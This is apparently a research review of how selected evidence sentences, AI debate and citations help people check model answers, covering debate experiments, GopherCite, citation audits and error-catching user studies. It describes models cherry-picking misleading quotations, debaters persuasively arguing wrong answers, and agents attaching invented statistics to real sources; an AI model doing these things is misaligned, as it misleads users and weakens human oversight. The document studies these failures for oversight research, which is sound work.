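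Even this small advantage depends on choosing the best agents after seeing the results. Perez and colleagues tested eight kinds of agent, and different ones did best on the two datasets. On RACE, the 73.2% came from two search agents that use word matching, while the BERT-based agents scored between 65.7% and 72.4%. On DREAM, the 83.8% came from a search agent that used the smaller of two BERT judges, and the best two on RACE scored only about 77%. Averaged over all eight kinds, accuracy was 69.8% on RACE and 77.8% on DREAM, practically the same as with sentences chosen by similarity to the question.

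The agent with the larger BERT judge reached only 75.0% on DREAM, which is surprising because it had been the most persuasive there in the first experiment. Perez and colleagues explain that it was worse than its smaller counterpart at supporting right answers (79.4% against 82.5%) and better at supporting wrong ones (38.7% against 34.6%). This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the fastText agent had the largest gap between right and wrong answers on DREAM and still reached only 77.3%.

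The pooled sentences have a clear advantage over the single sentence because they show people some evidence for each option. But this works only because the exam supplies the options. Someone who asks a real system when the Lenn bridge opened gets one date, without being told that the candidates are "3 May 1931" and "12 March 1932". The system would first have to come up with the alternatives itself.

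### Evidence that helps models but not people

A model can do well with sentences that would not help a person. Perez and colleagues trained a judge model on short RACE passages and tested it on long ones. It answered 44.1% of questions correctly with the full passage and up to 50.2% with sentences chosen by competing agents. Random sentences gave 44.7%, so the gain did not come just from shortening the text. Selecting sentences removed the judge's difficulty with long passages, but a person who can cope with 30 sentences mainly loses information.

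Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in *Evidence Sentence Extraction for Machine Reading Comprehension*. They trained a model to pick evidence sentences and gave its top three to GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, in place of the full text. On DREAM, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 57.7%. On RACE, accuracy was 58.9% with the selected sentences. The published full-text result was 59.0%, but Wang and colleagues got 56.8% when they repeated that test.

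They warn that such sentences "may still fail to convince human readers", but they did not have anyone answer questions from them. They compared the model's selection with sentences that people had marked as evidence, using F1, which combines the share of selected sentences that people had also marked with the share of marked sentences that the model found. F1 was 57.5% on the middle-school part of RACE and 60.8% on another dataset, MultiRC. These scores don't show how well people would answer from the selected sentences, since a different set from the marked one might serve them just as well.

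One of the mistakes shows why a selection can still mislead. The question was whom to call about lost keys. The text contains a notice that someone has found a set of keys, with Jane's number, next to a different notice with another number. The model picked the line "Please call 5016666", which supports a wrong option. Someone who sees only that line can't tell that it belongs to the other notice.

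Wang and colleagues also show that selected sentences can reveal the answer. To create training data, they used a formula that finds sentences sharing words with the correct answer. When they gave GPT these sentences, its accuracy on RACE jumped to 72.8%. But the formula requires the correct answer, so the selection itself was a hint. If researchers test people on evidence selected only for correct answers, people may likewise do well because the evidence always points to the right option. Perez and colleagues avoided this by selecting evidence for every option.

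Some questions can't be answered from a few sentences. When two people marked the evidence for 500 middle-school RACE questions, at least one found nothing to mark for 10.8% of the questions. Many of these asked for the best title or the main idea, or required outside knowledge. Of all the questions, 65.2% needed at least two sentences.

*Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) examines how much text people need. Designers of rationale models, beginning with Lei and colleagues, usually reward the models for keeping as few words as possible. Shen and colleagues built a model that selects a set share of the words in a film review, from 10% to 50%. They had 110 people guess whether reviews were positive or negative, either from the model's selection or from the same number of randomly chosen words. They used 100 reviews that the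 model had classified correctly.

When shown 10% of the words, people were right 61% of the time with the model's selection and 63% with random words. The paper's significance test doesn't show that random words were better, because it compares how often people answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right. The safer conclusion is that the shortest rationales were no better than random text. With 40% of the words, the model's selection was clearly better, with F1 scores of about 0.80 against 0.70. More words than that helped little.

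In Shen and colleagues' example of the problem, the word "life-affirming" led their model to correctly classify a review as positive, although the word did not express the reviewer's own opinion. A person who sees only such fragments can't tell whether a "not" came before them. Whole sentences avoid that problem, so the 40% figure doesn't carry over to evidence sentences. But a whole sentence can also be missing context that changes how it should be read, as when sentence 4 appears without sentence 5.

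The user study in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* is closer to how people would use such a system. Schuff, Adel and Vu showed 40 people 25 questions from HotpotQA, each with an answer and the sentences offered as its explanation, and asked whether the answer was correct. One group saw the correct answers with the sentences crowd workers marked. Each of the other three groups saw a different model's answers and sentences.

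Schuff and colleagues started from an existing model that often failed to display the sentence its answer came from. They call these missing sentences "silent facts". In a larger automatic test, 11.6% of this model's answers lay outside the sentences it displayed. They then built a model that first selects sentences and has to answer from those alone, which cut the figure to 1.5%. For another model, they changed the training to reward answers and explanations that fit together.

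People judged the new models' answers more accurately. The share of correct judgements rose by 9.2% with the model that answers only from its selected sentences and by 10.8% with the other. How often people accepted a wrong answer fell by 9.3% and 6.4%, respectively. This suggests that people need to see the sentence containing the answer. Standard scores don't measure whether a model shows that sentence. If it shows one of two relevant sentences but leaves out the one with the answer, it can still get half marks for its explanation.

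The standard score for answers and explanations combined ranked the three models in the reverse order of how well people judged their answers. With only three models, a perfect reversal would happen by chance one time in six. The groups were also small, at about ten people each, and they judged different answers because each model produced its own. Some of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to judge. Every group saw some supporting sentences, so the study can't show whether people did better with them than with the answer alone.

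### Would newer models change the results?

The models in these experiments are now outdated. The best judge that Perez and colleagues used answered 69.4% of RACE questions correctly. A year later, Berzak and colleagues measured 82.9% for a newer model, RoBERTa, and estimated that faulty questions made scores above 88.8% meaningless. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiments with current models.

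Better models might well improve the pooled evidence on longer documents, where the right sentences are harder to find than in an 18-sentence exam passage. They would probably help less with the single-sentence problem. On RACE, human annotators understood the passages better than any model of the time, yet the sentences they picked still doubled the share of people who chose a given wrong answer. A current model given the same task might be even more persuasive.

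Recent work on how language models select evidence has mostly compared their choices with people's. Brandl (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four openly available models to mark the parts of a text that explained their classifications, and found that agreement with human annotators depended heavily on the text's length and the task's difficulty. Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o, and found that even when the models judged a statement about a passage correctly, they often had trouble identifying the sentences they had used as evidence.

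Hwang and colleagues also had experts determine how much text each of 776 such statements requires, using exam questions from an extended version of RACE. A single sentence was enough for 388 statements, and 243 required several. For the remaining 145, the passage did not contain enough information, which a reader can only establish by reading all of it. A selector that displays one sentence would therefore leave half of these statements unsettled, even if it selected perfectly.

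## Evidence chosen by opposing sides

A system arguing that the Lenn bridge opened on "3 May 1931" has no reason to show sentence 5, which corrects that date, but a second system arguing for "12 March 1932" does. This is the main argument for *debate*, in which two advocates defend rival answers and a judge who can't read the source, or has little time to, decides between them. In a debate with several rounds, each side can go back to the source for text that responds to the other side's quotation, which wasn't possible in the 2019 free-for-all.

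Having an opponent also changes what a person can conclude from silence. If a single adviser shows no contrary evidence, there may be none, or the adviser may be hiding it. If an opponent has looked for contrary evidence and shows none, the answer is more likely to be right. Suppose the answer is right half of the time, an opponent of a wrong answer finds the correction with probability *q*, and right answers have no correction to find. An answer that the opponent fails to correct is then right with probability

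0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − *q*)) = 1 / (2 − *q*)

This is 50% if the opponent never finds the correction, 67% if they find it half the time, and 91% if they find it nine times out of ten. How much opposition helps therefore depends on how well the opponent searches.

Courts in common-law countries rely on a similar idea, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Each party has an advocate who is motivated to present the best evidence for its side. Critics of these courts say the outcome depends partly on which advocate is more skilled. An AI debate can reduce this problem by using the same model on both sides.

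### When the judge can skim the source

The main experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. The researchers kept the right option and one tempting wrong option for each question, so guessing is right half the time. Because they also assigned each advocate an answer, the quotations can't show why a model would have given that answer (claim 3).

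Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers. Each wrote an argument of up to 500 characters for an assigned answer option and supported it with one to three snippets from the story, of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus for every judge they convinced, and a larger one if their option was wrong. The judges were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds with the full story. They saw the story alone, with both sides' snippets, or with both sides' snippets and arguments.

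Despite the paper's title, the opposed quotations did help. They raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong option. For example, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 73.3% on questions whose wrong option had tempted both hurried and careful readers. The median time also fell from 69 to 54 seconds. Adding the arguments to the quotations then lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points. Clicking on a quotation took judges to its place in the story, so some of the benefit may have come from finding the right page rather than from the quotation itself.

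The arguments in this experiment did not respond to each other, which might explain why they did not help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Ten writers added counter-arguments, with further snippets if they wanted, and 16 judges had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. The arguments had no statistically significant effect. At the end, judges who saw the story and snippets were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. Those who also saw arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When abstaining paid better, judges were wrong 13.3% of the time with arguments and 13.7% without.

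Every judge in this second experiment saw snippets, so the experiment tests whether the advocates' prose adds anything to their quotations, not whether quotations from both sides are better than none.

### When the judge can't read the source

In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges could not read the story at all. The 19 participants, including 12 students from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. For comparison, other sessions had a single adviser, called a consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time and could write twice as much per turn.

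Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultations (p = 0.04), even though they saw less of the story in debates, 3.5% on average against 5.8% in consultations. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an opponent fails to refute it, so debaters need fewer quotations to support it. When a human consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges believed that answer 40% of the time, even though they could question the consultant for as long as they liked.

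Questioning also had a cost. A judge's score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who said "50%" at the start and stopped would score −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultations with a human, so the average judge of a consultation would have scored better by not starting.

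In one debate reproduced in the paper, a debater supplied evidence that the opponent had left out. The question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sells small arms to some Cubans. One debater argued, wrongly, that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted him telling them "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge gave this answer a probability of 70%. The other debater quoted later passages in which the Cubans, now under arrest, say a Russian has framed them, and in which Pashkov leaves in a stolen car an invoice he had taken from them. The judge ended up 99% sure of the right answer, that Pashkov was using the Cubans as scapegoats. In a consultation on the same question, the consultant used the same remark to argue for the wrong answer, and the judge did not reach the right one.

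Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and the judge saw the one the model rated most persuasive. A debate had three rounds of up to 150 words per side. In the main test, 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after hearing a single consultant. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

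In earlier work, readers with the full text scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions. Khan and colleagues consider this a lower bound for their own questions, which they filtered for clarity. If people who read the full story would score between 89% and 100% on those questions, the debates preserved between 70% and 97% of the gain from reading it. This is impressive for transcripts of at most 900 words, but it doesn't cleanly test whether quotations can replace the source (claim 1), because judges also read the debaters' arguments.

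Khan and colleagues tested quotations without arguments only on a model judge, which was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments evidently helped the wrong side more than the right one, which fits the small drop in accuracy that Parrish and colleagues saw in people.

### What a verified quotation guarantees

The software in Khan and colleagues' experiment ignores punctuation and capitalization, and labels a quotation as verified if the same string of words appears in the story. Judges were told to trust only verified quotations. In a survey of 16 of them, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

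A verified label guarantees that the quoted words appear in this order in the source. Without it, a judge who can't read the source could believe an invented story in which the wrong answer is correct. An opponent could object that the story was invented, but the judge would not know which side to believe.

The label doesn't guarantee that the quoted words are representative or settle the question, as sentence 4 of the bridge passage shows. "The bridge opened in 1931" would pass the check if the source read "Nobody now believes that the bridge opened in 1931", because the software accepts any unbroken fragment. The speaker may also be lying. Pashkov does say that he favours disturbances near the United States, but he is talking to the people he is about to frame. Because the check only prevents invented quotations, an omission can be exposed only by an opponent or someone who reads the source.

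### Why the results differ

| Study | Access to the source | Debaters | Exchange | Limit on quotations | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | Freelance writers | One argument per side | Three snippets of 250 characters per side | Story alone, or story and snippets |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 5 minutes | Freelance writers | Arguments and counter-arguments | As above, plus optional snippets | Story and snippets |
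| Michael and colleagues | None | Mostly student debaters, or GPT-4 | 2.7 rounds on average between humans, with questions from the judge | 250 characters per turn | Single consultant |
| Khan and colleagues | None | GPT-4-Turbo | Three rounds, with or without questions | Within 150 words per turn | Single consultant, or no help |

The four results conflict less than the titles suggest, and all of them can be true, because the comparison groups differ. The two earlier studies found that arguments add nothing for someone who already has the story and quotations from both sides. The two later studies found that two advocates are better than one for someone who has neither.

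Access to the source probably also matters. A judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the debaters' arguments, and can ignore the arguments. Of the 91 crowdworkers who answered Parrish and colleagues' survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. Judges who can't see the story have to rely on what the debaters give them.

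Michael and colleagues thought that letting judges ask questions might also be part of the explanation. Khan and colleagues later found the same accuracy whether or not judges could ask questions during a debate, which makes this unlikely. The amount of quotation doesn't seem to explain the difference either. The one-turn writers picked 2.4 snippets per argument on average, so their judges could have seen up to 1,200 characters of quotation across both sides. The student debaters quoted about 980 characters in an average debate.

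The debaters' skill more likely explains the difference between the last two studies. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as the debater, debate had no advantage over consultation (78% against 80%). GPT-4 quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the students did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who reached the right answer in 87% of the consultations in which it argued for the wrong one. Khan and colleagues used the newer model and selected among 16 drafts, and they found a 10-point advantage for debate. Human judges were less accurate in a further test with weaker models as debaters.

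### When opposition fails

The most common problem was that the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations. This contributed to 67% of the wrong judgements after debates in Khan and colleagues' experiment and 46% in the experiment with student debaters, although the second figure comes from only about 24 mistakes. Often the story contained a passage that would have settled the question, but nobody quoted it. Khan and colleagues therefore expect better debaters to produce better results. That seems reasonable for a short story, but a decisive sentence is much harder to find in a whole scientific literature.

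Better searching doesn't help if the text has no decisive sentence. In 26% of the wrong judgements after Khan and colleagues' debates, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text. Both sides may also have quotations that look equally good. In the two-turn study, writers arguing for the wrong answer were at a clear disadvantage on factual questions, but at much less of one on questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story.

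Sometimes both sides quote the same words. In one question about an alien ship's main concern, the right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. No quotation can show that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but a counter-argument came closer to ruling them out by quoting the ship's statement that its masters "merely wish to question and examine" the passengers.

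Judges also make mistakes when the evidence is in front of them. In 38% of the wrong judgements after the student debates, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In the one-turn study, each additional snippet under an option was associated with a rise of 2.8 percentage points in the share of judges who chose that option, so some people may judge by the number of snippets instead of how strong they are.

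All these experiments guaranteed that one of the two answers was right. If two systems argued for "3 May 1931" and "1926", one might quote sentence 5 to discredit the plaque, but neither would have a reason to quote sentence 7.

### Debate studies since 2025

More recent experiments have tested debate on other questions, but they don't separate the effect of quotations from that of the whole debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% after debates and fell by 1.3% after advice from a single adviser. This extends the advantage of debate from unfamiliar stories, on which people start out neutral, to a subject on which many already had strong opinions.

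*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028), so they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0, this is no evidence for the paper's claim that the benefit carried over to them.

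*Confirmation bias* (2025) raises a more serious challenge by pointing out that debate had beaten only consultants who were wrong half of the time. Across its two studies, people with structured assistance did no better overall than people who consulted an accurate model that was free to choose its own answer. The paper reports no known published experiment in which human judges did better with any such method than with a modern model of that kind. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts all its answers will be more accurate than Khan and colleagues' judges, who reached 88% with debate, but will catch none of the model's errors.

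## Ratings and audits: how often the cited text supports the answer

An ordinary assistant picks its own citations, with no opponent to challenge bad ones as there would be in a debate. A person checking its answer therefore depends on the cited text being relevant to it. Researchers measure how often it is by asking human raters or a model to compare answers with their cited text.

### What counts as support

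In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test of whether the text *P* that a system cites supports a statement *s*. The statement is *attributable to identified sources* (AIS) if a typical reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*".

The rater first has to work out what the statement means in context. In one of their examples, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". The rater should read this as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released" and compare that with the cited paragraph, which gives his date of birth and the album's release date. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but the test allows simple inferences, such as working it out from the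 two dates.

Raters say whether they understand the statement and, if they do, whether the cited text supports it. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023), three raters judged each answer this way, and the answer counted as attributable if at least two of them said the text supported it.

By design, the test does not assess whether the statement is true or how good the source is. The result depends on how much text *P* includes. "The Lenn bridge opened on 3 May 1931" passes if *P* is sentence 4 of the bridge passage but fails if *P* also includes sentence 5.

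### GopherCite: training a model to quote

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, describe GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with an exact quotation from a web page. Raters judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable and on-topic reply, and whether it was "supported", meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. (In this use, "plausible" describes the answer, not an explanation.)

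Unlike AIS, this standard required raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. Two raters could therefore follow the instructions correctly and still disagree about "3 May 1931" if only one knew the history of the bridge.

The training had four steps:

1. Menick and colleagues gave an existing language model, Gopher, a few examples and had it generate tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Raters picked out the good ones.
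2. They trained Gopher further on about 5,000 of these, so that it learned to write an answer followed by a page title and a quotation. While the model is quoting, the software can restrict it to strings of words that appear on the page.
3. Raters compared pairs of answers and chose the better one. From 33,242 rated pairs, a smaller *reward model* learned to predict which answer people would prefer and whether they would call it plausible and supported.
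4. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the answering model towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

They repeated this loop several times, collecting new ratings of the improved model's answers. To answer a question, the system runs a Google search, writes up to 64 candidate answers from the results, and shows the one with the highest predicted score.

Neither the raters nor the reward model saw the rest of the page. Menick and colleagues wanted the reward model to have the same information as a user, which is sensible, but this gave the answering model little reason to avoid quoting sentence 4 without sentence 5. They acknowledge that a model can cherry-pick quotations and suggest adding an opposing model, as in debate. They also don't try to ensure that the model based its answer on the quotation (claim 3).

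The main test used 115 questions that people had typed into Google. For comparison, raters also judged reference answers from the dataset, paired with different pieces of evidence:

| Answer | Evidence | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|---|
| GopherCite, best of 64 candidates | Model's quotation | 80.0% |
| GopherCite, first candidate | Model's quotation | 50.4% |
| Reference answer | Paragraph picked by a person | 83.5% |
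| Reference answer | Sentence most similar to question and answer | 51.3% |
| Reference answer | First sentence of the article | 19.1% |

The answers are the same in the last three rows, so the drop in the rating from 83.5% to 19.1% must come from the evidence. Someone who rejected every unsupported answer would therefore reject many correct ones whenever the system chose quotations badly.

On 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported 67% of the time. When the system attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest predicted scores and said "I don't know" to the rest, the figures rose above 90% for the Google questions and above 80% for the Reddit ones.

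Menick and colleagues warn that "not all claims supported by evidence are true", and they demonstrate it with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods. Raters found 59.3% of the system's answers plausible and supported. When raters judged the same answers without the quotations, but with a list of known right and wrong answers, they rated only 22.4% true. So at least 36.9% of the answers were plausible and supported but false. Someone who accepted all the plausible and supported answers and rejected the rest would have caught at most 52% of the false ones.

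For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues explain that it is hard to find a page stating that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the system has nothing to quote for a truthful answer. The original Gopher model, which gave no quotations, was truthful more often (31.0%), though it also avoided more questions. TruthfulQA is an unusually hard test, and the gap is presumably smaller for ordinary questions. But the result shows directly that supporting evidence can fail to expose wrong answers (claim 2) even when raters read all of it.

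### Citation recall and citation precision

A long answer may contain dozens of statements, some with several citations and some with none. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, therefore use two measures:

- *citation recall*: the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support
- *citation precision*: the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to

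Recall and precision are each easy to maximize without the other. A system could get high recall by citing every page on the web after every sentence, but almost none of those citations would support the sentence. It could get perfect precision by citing a single page correctly in a long answer, which would leave most of the answer without citations.

Suppose an assistant makes five statements about the Lenn bridge and cites six pages, A to F:

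| Statement | Citations | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Lenn bridge joins Harrow and Aldby. | A (full support) | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| It opened on 12 March 1932, with a toll of sixpence for a car. | B (date only), C (toll only) | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| A flood had broken the middle pier. | D (about another flood) | No | 0 of 1 |
| The county dropped the toll in 1950. | None | No | None |
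| Lorries have used another crossing since 1994. | E (full support), F (no support) | Yes | 1 of 2 |

Recall is 3/5 = 60% and precision is 4/6 = 67%. B and C each support only half of their statement, but both count because together they support all of it. If B had also given the toll, C would no longer count.

All five statements are true, so a recall of 60% doesn't mean that 40% of an answer is false. If the assistant had instead given the date as 3 May 1931 and B had been a page about the plaque, the answer would be wrong but both scores would be the same.

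### The baseline from 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations, and had 34 trained annotators rate the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to (precision).

| System | Recall | Precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
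|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

YouChat, which rarely supported its statements with citations, pulled average recall down to the often-quoted 51.5%. Without it, the average was 65%. Recall also varied by type of question: it was 63.4% for Google queries with a short factual answer on Wikipedia and 44.3% for essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford.

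The systems with the least accurate citations seemed the most useful (the correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96). Liu and colleagues suggest this is because some systems copied closely from the pages they cited. Copied text is nearly always supported, but it may not answer the question. For example, when they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate statements about biological evolution.

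This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from the averages of just four systems, whose usefulness scores differ by less than 0.3 points. It can't show that, within one system, the more useful answers have worse citations. Annotators also rated usefulness before they saw any citations, so the result shows that an answer can seem very helpful without good support, but not that people are content with bad citations.

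### Audits since 2025

The best-known recent audit is *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025). Its system, SourceCheckup, uses language models to check medical answers. According to the 2024 preprint (*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*), one prompt splits an answer into separate medical facts, and another asks a model to decide whether the cited source contains each one.

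Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Whole answers fail more often than individual statements because one unsupported statement is enough to fail an answer. If 30% of statements lacked support at random, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported.

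General-purpose assistants have similar problems. Particle.news' *Audit Finds AI Search Frequently Makes Unsupported Claims* describes an audit by Salesforce AI Research that used 303 queries. The rate of unsupported claims was about 23% for Bing Chat, 31% for Perplexity's search, 47% for GPT-4.5 and 97.5% for Perplexity's deep-research agent. A language model did the scoring, and a figure as extreme as 97.5% deserves some suspicion until people have checked it.

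Sometimes the source itself is the problem. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that the tools invented links and cited copies of news articles. In an audit using 250 health questions, reported by BMJ Future Health (2026), no chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that a source can exist and support a claim but still not suit the user's purpose, for example because it is out of date or concerns a different group of patients. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) addresses part of this by checking whether the sources that support each statement are credible, for GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat.

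The most recent of these audits covers *deep-research agents*, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions. Citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

In such a system, several models pass text to one another. Searchers extract or summarize web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues traced each unsupported sentence back through these stages and sorted the errors into four types:

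- *hallucination*: the material that the model received doesn't fully support the sentence
- *uncited input reliance*: the sentence relies on material that had no citation
- *uncited output*: the material had a citation, but the model left it out
- *insufficient citations*: the model kept only some of the citations that the sentence needs

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose at the orchestrator, even though it made mistakes in only 31% of the sentences sampled from its output, compared with 71% for the researcher. Many of the researcher's mistakes never reach the report. The method also works backward from the final report and stops at the first error it finds, so if the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator.

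About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise invented statistic attached to a real source that doesn't contain it. Citation recall counts all these errors the same way, but a reader can see a missing citation on the page and has to open the cited source to discover that a statistic was invented.

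The most reliable material in AI-Q was text extracted word for word from a single page, which had mistakes in 3.8% of cases. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator these extracts instead of the researcher's notes. On a larger set of 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about as much. The standard errors for recall were 3 to 4 points, so chance could account for gains of this size.

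The 51.5% from 2023 and these newer figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't establish a trend. The audits used different questions and graders, and Liu and colleagues counted whole sentences, while Wu and colleagues counted separate facts. A sentence with one supported and one unsupported fact scores zero by the first method and half by the second. The assistants in the 2025 audits also have successors, whose rates may differ.

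### How far raters and model graders agree

Judging support is harder than it sounds. Liu and colleagues had three people annotate 250 answers independently, and any two of them agreed 82.2% of the time on whether the citations supported a statement. Some of that agreement is luck. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

About half of the statements had full support, so two people guessing at that rate would agree half the time, and κ is roughly 0.64. In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, pairs of graduate students chose among six labels for each of 50 sentences and reached κ = 0.71. Rashkin and colleagues describe agreement between their raters as moderate to high.

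Model graders come fairly close to this. Hirsch and colleagues' automatic method, which uses GPT-5 mini, matched the final human label for 76% of the 50 sentences (κ = 0.62). With so few sentences, the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower. In the SourceCheckup preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

Even 88% leaves room for a noticeable distortion. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 12% of supported statements and wrongly passes 12% of unsupported ones. If 24% of statements really lack support, it will report

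0.24 × 0.88 + 0.76 × 0.12 = 30%

An error of this size matters a great deal when two systems are a few points apart, but not much when one has a recall of 59% and the other 7%.

### A rater is not a user

Raters look at every citation because that is their job. Menick and colleagues told their raters that the answers came from an "untrustworthy" model, and in the first round of recruitment only 24 of 100 candidates agreed with the researchers often enough to qualify. Liu and colleagues' annotators spent about four minutes on each answer with citations. Hirsch and colleagues' annotators needed about ten minutes per task to check a single sentence.

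Citation recall measures how much support a person could find by opening every citation. Someone who wants to know when a bridge opened will not do that, and Liu and colleagues concede that users may not check sources at all. Ratings by physicians have the same limit.

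## Source passages against written explanations: experiments on catching errors

Four experiments published between 2023 and 2026 tested whether people catch a model's errors when given source passages or written explanations.

A written explanation is the obvious alternative to source text because it is usually shorter and addresses the question directly. Someone checking the date of the Lenn bridge might be shown the whole ten-sentence source passage or an explanation such as "The bridge opened on 3 May 1931, as the plaque on its east pier confirms."

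In the two experiments with the simplest comparison, people decided faster with a written explanation than with source passages and were about as accurate overall, but they missed far more errors. The other two experiments help explain why.

### Fast decisions and missed errors

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers each judge whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims were a sample of 200, half of them true, from FoolMeTwice, a dataset whose contributors use Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool other people. Each sampled claim takes at least two Wikipedia sentences to settle.

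The participants were split into five groups of 16. The first saw only the claims. The second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant, averaging 188 words each. The third saw a short explanation in which ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) used the same ten paragraphs to say whether the claim was true and why. The fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and the fifth saw the paragraphs together with the explanation.

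People were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They needed 2.53 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and only 1.01 with the explanation, which therefore looks like the better choice. But ChatGPT's verdict was right for only 78% of the claims, and the averages hide what happened on the rest. The table splits each group's accuracy by whether that verdict was right, including for groups that never saw it:

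| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Ten paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

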